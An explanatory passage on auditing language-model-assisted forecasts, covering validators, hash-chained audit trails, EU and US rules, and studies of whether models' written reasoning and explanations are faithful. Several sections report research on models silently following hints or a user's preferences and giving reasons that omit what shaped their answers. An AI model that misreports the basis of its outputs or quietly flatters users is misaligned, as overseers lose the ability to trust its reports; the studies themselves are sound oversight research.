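To catch errors like these, developers can add a domain validator, which is code that checks a record against the facts and limits of a particular business. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues, 2026) describes one for energy policy. The researchers simulate how many Irish dairy farms will install solar panels by 2040. A language model helped them draft scenarios, such as an energy crisis or the withdrawal of subsidies, each with values for variables including grants, loan rates and electricity prices. The simulation runs without the language model.

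Before each simulation, the validator checks that:

- all required fields are present;
- numerical ranges are valid, and no lower bound exceeds its upper bound;
- the values stay within the limits set for the policy;
- no range has collapsed to a single value, unless the researchers fixed it on purpose.

Suppose a draft puts the loan rate between 6.4% and 3%. A schema that checks each number separately would accept both, but the validator would reject the pair. The language model also helped to set five weights for how strongly farmers respond to things like grants and loan rates, and the prompt required these to sum to 1. Code can check that too. (The published weights do sum to 1.)

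All six exploratory scenarios in the final set passed, but Faiud and colleagues had already rejected or revised implausible drafts. They don't report how many, so the study gives no estimate of how often the checks catch an error. The listed checks also don't compare the values with the scenario's name. A scenario called "subsidy withdrawal" with a 60% grant would pass as long as 60% was within the policy limits, though anyone who read the file would notice the mismatch at once.

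For the promotion record, a validator might contain five checks:

| Check | Source needed besides the record | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The final figure equals the baseline plus the adjustment | None | 1520 instead of 1250 |
| The adjustment is no larger than 50% | Company policy | 250% instead of 25% |
| The baseline matches the stored forecast | Forecasting program | A baseline that the model copied wrongly |
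| The calendar lists a promotion for this product and week | Promotion calendar | A promotion that belongs to week 23 |
| The increase is within the range of past promotions | Sales history | 45% for a product that has never gained more than 20% |

Checks further down the table are more useful to the planner but depend on more outside data. If marketing forgot to update the calendar, the fourth check would pass a promotion that no longer exists.

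When a check fails, the software also needs a rule for handling the record. Li recommends failing closed, which means stopping the record and asking a person, at least where safety is at stake. Automatic repair is risky because it may change the wrong field. Software could recompute the total of 1,520 as 1,250, but the mistake might be in the percentage, since 1,520 would be correct for an increase of 52%.

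Some developers use a second language model for the checking instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this with a model that could read the tools' specifications. It fixed 90 of the wrong selections but overturned 175 correct ones. On that evidence, developers should use ordinary code for any rule that can be written that way.

### What an auditor needs to reconstruct a forecast

If the record passes all five checks and the planner approves it, but the shop sells only 700 units in week 32, someone has to find out how the forecast was produced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical inquiry at a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with which prompt and settings, and who approved it. In many companies,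 that information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and emails.

Their proposal is an audit trail, a single log of events in time order that covers both the technical changes and the decisions people made about them. It goes further than the revision trace from the case studies, because it also covers the model, its training and the approvals. Each event has a small set of common fields and a section for details. For the promotion example, the entry might look like this, with most of the details invented and the hashes shortened:

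```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0417",
  "timestamp": "2026-07-20T09:14:06Z",
  "system": "demand-planning",
  "actor": "forecast-adjuster",
  "event_type": "ForecastAdjusted",
  "model_id": "adjuster-3.2",
  "dataset_id": "documented-adjustments-v4",
  "deployment_id": "retail-north-07",
  "details": {
    "inputs": [
      {"file": "baseline-2026-W32", "hash": "9c1e"},
      {"file": "promotion-calendar-v12", "hash": "77ab"},
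      {"file": "email-5581", "hash": "e20f"}
    ],
    "prompt_version": "adjust-v18",
    "temperature": 0,
    "tool_results": [
      {"tool": "calendar_lookup", "result": "promotion, week 32"}
    ],
    "edit": {"before": 1000, "after": 1250, "adjustment_pct": 25},
    "stated_reason": "promotion",
    "checks_passed": ["schema", "sum", "limit", "baseline", "calendar", "history"]
  },
  "prev_hash": "b07d",
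  "curr_hash": "41fa"
}
```

The planner's approval is a separate event:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0418",
  "timestamp": "2026-07-20T10:02:51Z",
  "system": "demand-planning",
  "actor": "planner-12",
  "event_type": "Approval",
  "model_id": "adjuster-3.2",
  "deployment_id": "retail-north-07",
  "details": {
    "approves": "evt-0417",
    "rationale": "In line with the spring promotion",
    "scope": "this product, week 32 only"
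  },
  "prev_hash": "41fa",
  "curr_hash": "c85b"
}
```

The list of inputs should contain everything the model received, including material that the record doesn't cite. Here the list includes the sales director's email, which the planner never saw in the record and which a log of only the cited evidence would have left out.

A hash is a short code that a standard function computes from a file's contents. If someone edits the calendar, its hash changes. The example software from Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of the requests and replies by default, which limits the exposure of sensitive text. The company can use a hash to confirm that a stored copy is the original, but it can't recover the calendar from the hash, so it must also keep the file.

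The prompt and model versions matter because either can change between forecasts. If the company switched from prompt 17 to prompt 18 in early July, and forecasts for promotions rose by a fifth in the same week, the auditor can start by checking whether the new prompt caused the rise. Tool results also need to be copied into the log, because the same calendar lookup may return something different in September.

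The training lineage begins with the `dataset_id`, which leads to earlier events that record the documented adjustments used for fine-tuning, the approval to use them, and the model's test results before release. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't trace the original training data, but it can log the model's name and release, the terms of use, and the provider's documentation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that providers could also publish signed references to their own logs, so an auditor can verify the link to those logs without seeing their contents.

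An auditor also has to know that nobody has rewritten the log. For this purpose, the software links the events in a chain of hashes:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of event $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the event before it, and $\|$ means the software joins the two. SHA-256 computes the hash. The approval above therefore begins with 41fa, the hash of the adjustment. If someone later changed the 25 to 15, the adjustment's hash would no longer be 41fa, and a program that recomputed the chain would stop at that entry.

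A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute every later hash, so the chain alone isn't enough. A simple chain also still verifies after someone deletes its newest entries, although Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing it shows whether the log has been cut short. The company needs to store the latest hash somewhere else, for instance with an outside timestamping service, which they also suggest. They leave it to future research to study whether auditors find such trails useful.

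### Linking a claim to its source

The log entry identifies the calendar file but not the line that supports the 25%. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, proposes a finer link for financial planning. In one example, a business unit's operating expenses differ from its third-quarter plan by 1.84 million, and its controller comments that contractors became permanent staff sooner than planned. The system stores the link between the comment and the difference as an item of its own, with:

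- a type, which can be causal driver, supporting evidence or correlation;
- a confidence, here 0.82;
- the name of the person who confirmed it;
- the page of the memo that it came from.

In the promotion example, the calendar entry might be classed as a causal driver of the expected sales, and a heatwave in the same week as only a correlation. These types describe how each factor relates to sales. "Causal driver" means that the promotion raises sales, but it doesn't show whether the promotion led the model to write 25%.

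Lunyakin has so far tested the links to sources but not the types, using 145 questions about company reports and a small language model. Each of the 426 pieces of evidence the system selected led back to a page in a particular company's filing. Its answers also cited sources more accurately than answers based on an ordinary keyword search, scoring 0.515 against 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The answers themselves were no better than those from keyword search. A strict automatic scorer marked 11.0% of them correct, compared with 11.7% for keyword search. When another language model reviewed a sample of 30 questions more leniently, the figures were 30% and 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. For questions that named a financial period, 70 of the 341 pieces of evidence came from a different period. An auditor could trace each of these to its exact page, much as a planner could open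 the calendar and find a promotion in week 23.

### What law and bank supervision ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Ojewale and colleagues summarize Article 12 as requiring providers to build automatic logging into these systems so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively.

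These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. It covers systems that assign tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and safety components in the management of road traffic or the supply of water or electricity. It does not cover a sales forecast for washing powder, and very likely does not cover stock transfers between warehouses or a staff schedule based only on availability.

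Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization relies on a system from this list for a decision that significantly affects them. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The organization must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the procedure. A worker could therefore learn that software had ranked the staff for night shifts, and learn the manager's grounds for the decision, even if nobody had examined what happened inside the model.

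The best-known US rules on documenting models are for banks. Lunyakin cites guidance from 2011, which called for records detailed enough for an independent person to understand and challenge a model. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

One of them is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not cover generative AI, AI agents or simple arithmetic, and that banks will face no criticism for departing from it. If a bank used the method in the promotion example to forecast how much cash its branches need, the guidance would cover the statistical baseline but not the language model's adjustment or the final multiplication.

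The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, addresses part of this gap with a framework for bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is now the agency's term for AI in general.) One of the framework's sixteen components covers documentation and auditability. According to the OCC (2026), controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

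The American bank guidance does not apply to retailers, bus networks or city governments. Neither it nor the AI Act requires the log entry above for the washing powder forecast, so the company would keep the entry for its own use.

### Why the log can't settle the cause

Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". The promotion entry shows that the model received the baseline, the calendar and the email, raised the figure from 1,000 to 1,250 on 20 July, and wrote "promotion" in the reason field. The entry, like the revision trace, would look the same if the model had taken the figure from the email.

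Adding the model's written reasoning to the log wouldn't establish whether the email affected the forecast, because that reasoning is also model output and may not reflect how the model produced the forecast. But the log entry does show that the email was in the input, which gives the auditor reason to suspect it. The entry also preserves the files, prompt and settings for that run, so an engineer can remove the email and run the forecast again as long as the same version of the model is still available.

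## Tests that change the input

For the counterfactual test, an engineer deletes the promotion from the calendar and reruns the model. If the new forecast is 1,000, the promotion made a difference and the stated reason passes. If the forecast is still 1,250, the promotion wasn't necessary to reach that figure, and the engineer should look at the other inputs, starting with the sales director's email. A forecast of 1,100 would mean the promotion accounts for only part of the increase.

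A fall to 1,000 doesn't explain why the model chose 25% and not 15%. To test that, the engineer can keep the promotion and change its details, for example from 30% off to 10% off. The engineer can also read the reason the model gives when the promotion is removed. If the model still writes 1,250 but now cites "seasonal demand", it was probably fitting reasons to a figure that came from somewhere else.

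### Two causes at once

Deleting one fact at a time can mislead, because the promotion and the email may interact. The table shows the forecasts an engineer would see in four different situations:

| What produces the increase | Full input | Promotion deleted | Email deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promotion | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| The email | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
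| Either one is enough | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Only the two together | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If either the promotion or the email is enough on its own, deleting one at a time never changes the forecast, and the engineer might conclude that neither mattered. If the forecast depends on both together, deleting the promotion changes it to 1,000, so "promotion" passes the test even though the email was just as necessary. Testing every combination takes four runs for two facts but 1,024 for ten, so in practice engineers can test only the combinations they suspect matter.

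Deleting week 32 can also cause a problem if it was the only entry in the calendar. The file is then empty, and the model may react to the apparently missing data rather than to the removed promotion. Moving the promotion to another week would avoid this.

### Telling an effect from random variation

The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose the model adds 25% in 80% of runs, whatever the calendar contains. A single rerun without the promotion would then return a lower figure one time in five, making it look as if the promotion had caused the increase when it had no effect.

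The remedy is to run each version many times and compare rates. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in language models, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the system renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

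For the claims in their data set, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They leave out the cases in between. If the model raised the washing powder forecast in 27 of 30 runs with the promotion, removing the promotion would count as changing the behaviour if the model then raised the forecast in 2 of 30 runs, but not if it still did so in 24.

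They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine turning from Sarah into Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs them about $1 to $2. (They also use the results to train models to predict their own behaviour.)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much like deleting the promotion. A model was given news articles in its prompt and wrote out its reasoning before answering questions about future events. The researchers removed an article and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to match. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly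 with the size of the change in the reasoning (0.22).

The model did much better with fabricated evidence that the researchers had inserted, omitting its influence from the reasoning only 2.9% of the time. A promotion calendar is ordinary evidence, so the 23% figure is probably more relevant to a planner, though it comes from one fairly small model that forecasts events rather than sales.

### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

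A planner usually can't rerun the model and has to decide from the explanation alone. The worry that such explanations may leave out the real cause goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which showed that models could follow a biasing hint in a question without mentioning it.

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, so tests based on them reveal less and less, according to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They propose a different test. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. With medical data, the test works like this:

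1. The model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same data, who differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the answer, and guesses what the first model will answer for the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
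4. The first model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check the guesses.

A guess counts as right if it matches the model's answer, even if the model's answer is medically wrong. The researchers then compute the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of right guesses with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 30%. This is a net figure, since over 100 cases the explanations may have corrected nine guesses and spoiled three. A score of 100% means the predictor guessed every case correctly with the explanations, zero means they didn't change its accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

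Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. Six of the data sets are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every question has two possible answers. Five predictors made the guesses, and the table gives their average accuracy for some of the models:

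| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest scores of all 18 models. Every model's explanations helped on average, but predictors given them still misjudged each model in more than 17% of cases. Within the Qwen family, larger models scored higher, while the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The explanations written for users averaged about 135 words. For the Qwen models, where the researchers could make the comparison, these explanations helped more than the models' much longer written reasoning.

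### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

A predictor might benefit from any sensible text about the case, even if the text doesn't describe the model's actual reasons. Without an explanation, for example, the predictors too often predicted a different answer for the second patient. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With the explanation, that rate fell to 18.2%.

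To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The models' own explanations were still better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

But the advantage is small compared with the total benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, which had no access to how the first model reached its answer. The borrowed explanations therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a high NSG alone doesn't show that an explanation reports the model's own reasons.

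One of their examples illustrates the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about a similar employee with more education and longer service, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors guessed the model's answer correctly after reading its own explanation, but incorrectly after reading the other model's.

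Some explanations were badly misleading. Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% left all five predictors guessing wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and explained that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. These percentages may include cases that were hard to guess, because an explanation could count as misleading even if the predictors hadn't been right beforehand.

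NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made its moral choices harder to predict.

It is unclear how these results carry over to plans. Every question in the study had a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two actions, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the promotion example, the predictor would have to guess a number, and someone would have to decide whether 1,240 counts as a match for 1,250. If marketing moved the promotion to week 33, the predictor would have to guess two numbers. A staff schedule may have hundreds of fields that depend on each other, and an explanation might help predict some of them and mislead about others. Mayne and colleagues call the extension from classification to free text an open problem.

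### Asking the model what would change its answer

A planner could ask the model what it would do in a different case instead of guessing. Suppose the model raises forecasts for any discount of 15% or more, and this week's discount is 30%. The planner asks what change would keep the forecast at the baseline. The useful answer is a discount just below 15%. "No promotion at all" is also true, but the planner would learn little from it. "A discount of 25%" is false, because the model would still raise the forecast.

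Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models rarely give the useful kind of answer. They tested seven models on three small data sets, on income, house prices and heart disease. The income set, for instance, contained all 1,920 combinations of age and education, and each model predicted whether the person in each one earned more than $50,000. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's answer flipped. They then asked the model to change a person's details to reverse its prediction, and tested the edited version in a fresh conversation.

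When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always succeeded, but with far bigger edits than necessary. When asked what would push a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house in the data, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the edits were usually too small to flip the answer. On the income data, the share of edits that flipped it fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all models and data sets, the models found the smallest change 2.9% of the time when asked for any change and 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

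Random variation doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 was always right about which of four cases was closest to the original. A more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to, and it often wrote as if it had to fool some other classifier. Telling it to predict its own answer barely helped.

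A follow-up study using text instead of tables found more favourable results for large models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit movie reviews just enough to flip the models' own verdicts. They set the same task for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its verdict on 3% of the reviews and the largest on 82%. For the Qwen models, the range was 17% to 94%. Over both tasks, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

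The two studies are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues set an easier task. Changing "dull" to "engaging" flips a review, and making that edit doesn't require finding the exact point where the verdict changes. They also measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. So a large model can probably name a change that would bring the forecast back to the baseline, but the planner shouldn't rely on it for the 15% threshold. The planner can easily test either kind of answer by running the model on the changed input.

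Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their verdict before editing the text. The explanations became more plausible, as the edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't become more faithful, as the edits didn't reliably flip more verdicts. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate on reviews dropped from 94% to 83%.

### Preferences that go unmentioned

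The sales director's email contains a preference, not a fact about demand. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studies how often models adapt an answer to a user's preferences without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Its questions involve opinion or expertise, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the input includes a clue to what the user wants to hear.

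The researchers varied where the clue appeared and how explicit it was. It appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool that looks up emails or notes. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them. They tested 15 models on 5,000 inputs with a clue and 100 without one. Another language model judged whether each answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to adapt the answer.

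Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's side, depending on how the model received the clue. To limit coincidental matches, the researchers counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue.

All 15 models were less likely to mention that they had adapted their answer to the user's preference when the clue came from a tool instead of the user, and when they had to infer the preference. The share of all answers that took the user's side without the reasoning mentioning it was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool. Both conditions apply when forecasting software retrieves an email that only hints at the figure its author wants.

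Instructing models to name the source of everything that shaped their answers narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they disclosed less about preferences in the user's message.

These figures show what the reasoning leaves out, but not that the preference caused any particular answer. They also come from conversations about opinions, not from forecasts.

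### Objections to these tests

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which change the input, don't suit self-explanations. They set simulatability aside in a footnote and mention the work on NSG only in passing, so they don't say whether their objections apply to it, but some do.

They object, for example, that researchers often treat a single run as conclusive although outputs vary. Mayne and colleagues also used one answer per case for their 2026 scores, but they estimated how much this matters. They had two models answer each question many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, that predictor would score 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains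 about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, so if the forecast changes after the engineer edits a fact, that fact may not be the cause. Mayne and colleagues put every case into the same template, so only the facts differ. They also tried three versions of the instructions with one model, and its NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. But a stable average doesn't rule out that a comma changed the one forecast under review. The engineer can check for this by making a harmless edit, such as reordering the calendar, and seeing whether the forecast changes then too.

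Another objection is that a model may rely on what it already knows instead of the input. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model may continue to call a review positive after researchers have removed every positive word. A forecasting model might likewise associate early August with promotions and add 25% even when the calendar lists none. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, and in the promotion example it would be, because the record cites the calendar. NSG handles such cases fairly well, since a predictor also gets credit for correctly guessing that the answer will stay the same.

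NSG does less to address interacting causes. Each pair of cases differs in at most two features, which allows for some interactions but not for those among three or more features. The score also cannot separate the effects of two features that change together.

Finally, edited inputs may read unnaturally, which can cause the model to refuse to answer or respond to patterns left by the editing. Mayne and colleagues avoid this for the six tables by using cases already in the data. A retailer could do the same by comparing week 32 with a past week that had no promotion. The baseline, the weather and competitors' prices would also differ, so the comparison would be more natural but less precise than deleting one line from the calendar.

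A newer study criticizes simulatability itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. Yet on several data sets the predictors matched it in more than 70% of cases without any explanation or example. The predictors seem to have solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed their predictions only a little.

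When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the best-scoring explanation simply revealed them. For instance, it linked "Class_0" with "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier works.

Both problems affect the NSG study less. It subtracts the accuracy that predictors reach without the explanation, and it always shows them the model's original answer, so repeating that answer doesn't raise an explanation's score. But the success of borrowed explanations suggests that much of the gain still comes from general information about the task. Nobody knows the true reasons for the 18 models' answers, so the researchers couldn't check the scores against them.

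Mayne and colleagues describe NSG as an average-case measure that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A retailer could use it to compare two models before buying one. But if the planner and the sales director disagree about week 32, the engineer still has to rerun that forecast without the promotion, without the email, and with neither, enough times to rule out chance.

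## Tests that edit the written reasoning or look inside the model

If the forecast falls to 1,000 after the engineer deletes the promotion from the calendar, the calendar entry affected the forecast. The word "promotion" in the model's record may not have affected it. The model could have derived the 25% directly from the calendar and added the reason as a label, or it could have written the reason first and derived the 25% from it. To find out which happened, the engineer has to keep the input the same and edit what the model wrote.

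### Which field comes first

The original record needs no such experiment, because its reason comes after the figure and so can't have influenced it. The order also affects accuracy. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid a few numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked models to combine them with a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary token-by-token model, got 91.8% of the answers right when it wrote its reasoning first, and 29.4% when it had to start with the answer. A schema that begins with the forecast also makes a model answer first, unless the model can reason before the record starts.

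The diffusion language models in this study start with a row of blanks. At each step, they predict all the blanks at once, keep the most probable predictions and blank out the rest. The score of one such model, LLaDA, fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer had to come first. Easy tokens tend to become final before hard ones, wherever they are in the text. LLaDA's answer became final after an average of about 10 of 256 steps for a simple sum and about 203 for the most complicated formula.

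In a diffusion model's record, the 25 can therefore stand above the word "promotion" and still become final after it. An auditor can't tell from the order of the fields which was settled first, and would need a log of the step at which each became final. Answers that become final late can also be wrong. LLaDA got only one of the 109 most complicated problems right. It also tolerated answer-first output less well when the answer was about as easy as the steps leading to it, and when the researchers allowed a longer output. Dream, a diffusion model derived from a token-by-token model, was much more sensitive to the order than LLaDA on a set of school maths problems.

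### Changing the reason and keeping the input

Suppose the retailer moves the reason ahead of the figure. The engineer can then take a finished record, cut it off before the adjustment, change "promotion" to "no promotion", and have the model continue from there:

```json
{
  "week": "2026-W32",
  "baseline_units": 1000,
  "reason": "no promotion",
  "adjustment_pct":
```

The calendar in the input still lists the promotion. Together with the earlier test on the calendar, there are four simple outcomes:

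| Forecast without the promotion in the calendar | Forecast with only the reason field edited | Likely source of the 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | The calendar, by way of the written reason |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | The calendar directly |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | Something else, such as the email |
| 1,250 | 1,000 | The written reason, which the model supplies even without a promotion in the calendar |

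In the second row, "promotion" is a faithful reason, although writing it had no effect on the forecast. A planner who only reads the record would be well informed, but one who corrects the reason field and expects the forecast to change would get 1,250 again.

The edit also creates a contradiction, since the record now denies a promotion that the calendar lists. A model that keeps its forecast at 1,250 may be relying on the better evidence. "No promotion" also doesn't imply one particular figure, because there could be another reason to raise the forecast. Researchers can avoid the second problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text.

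### Do models follow their own checklists?

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) does this with four tasks in which the model fills in an intermediate structure before giving its decision. Developers like this arrangement because an expert can, in principle, change the decision by correcting the structure. For instance, a teacher could change one item of a grading checklist and expect a new grade.

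The team tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Falcon, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. If a model's structure was right, they introduced an error that implied a different decision, and if it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct structure. They then put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply and let the model add only the decision.

The paper's instructions make the grade equal to the number of checklist items marked true. In one example, a model graded a chemistry answer against eight items, marked seven as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly wrote 6. In another example, the model marked four items as true but gave a grade of 6. The paper describes this checklist as supporting the 6, although the rule calls for a 4. When the researchers supplied the correct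 checklist, with two true items, the model wrote 2.

The main score requires the decision to match the structure both before and after the edit:

$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(m_i)=y_i \;\text{ and }\; C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\,\big]$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's structure in case $i$, $y_i$ is its decision, and the asterisk marks the versions after the edit. $C$ is the fixed rule, which for grading counts the true items. The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the twelve models, the results were:

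| Task | Structure edited | Decision matched before the edit | Decision matched after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Query on the table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting what a program returns | Line-by-line trace of its variables | 46% | 30% | 23% |

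The percentages in the first column are already low, so the models often contradicted structures they had just written. Formatting problems may explain some of this, because the researchers specified a layout in the prompt and extracted answers by pattern matching, without enforcing a schema. The smallest Llama model scored 0% on the table task, where the answer is either true or false, which looks more like the result of unusable output than of wrong answers.

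Larger models followed the grading checklist fairly well, but on the program task they followed the trace less well than smaller models did. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases but followed an edited one in only 17%. It can probably work out what a short program returns from the code alone, without the trace. A forecasting model that can read the calendar could likewise make its forecast without relying on the reason field.

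Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a drawback for planners, who edit records to correct them. But all the corrections were to cases the model had got wrong, which were probably harder, so whether an edit introduced or corrected an error may not explain the whole difference.

Telling the models to trust the structure had mixed effects. The strongest prompt described the structure as "the ultimate truth" and included an instruction to follow it even against common sense. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's score on both conditions rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for fact-checking. Fine-tuning the model on examples of followed edits raised its grading score to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 63% to 92%, but its score for following edits stayed at about 30%.

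### Letting code take the last step

In a further experiment, the model copied the structure into a call to an external tool, and ordinary code applied the rule to produce the decision. The researchers measured the gap between the share of decisions that matched the structure before the edit and the share that matched both before and after it. With the tool, the gap fell below 3 percentage points for most of the eight models they compared. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on grading because they often failed to copy the checklist correctly.

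Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent noncompliance came from the models' difficulty applying the rule. In the program task, however, they think the larger models were bypassing the trace.

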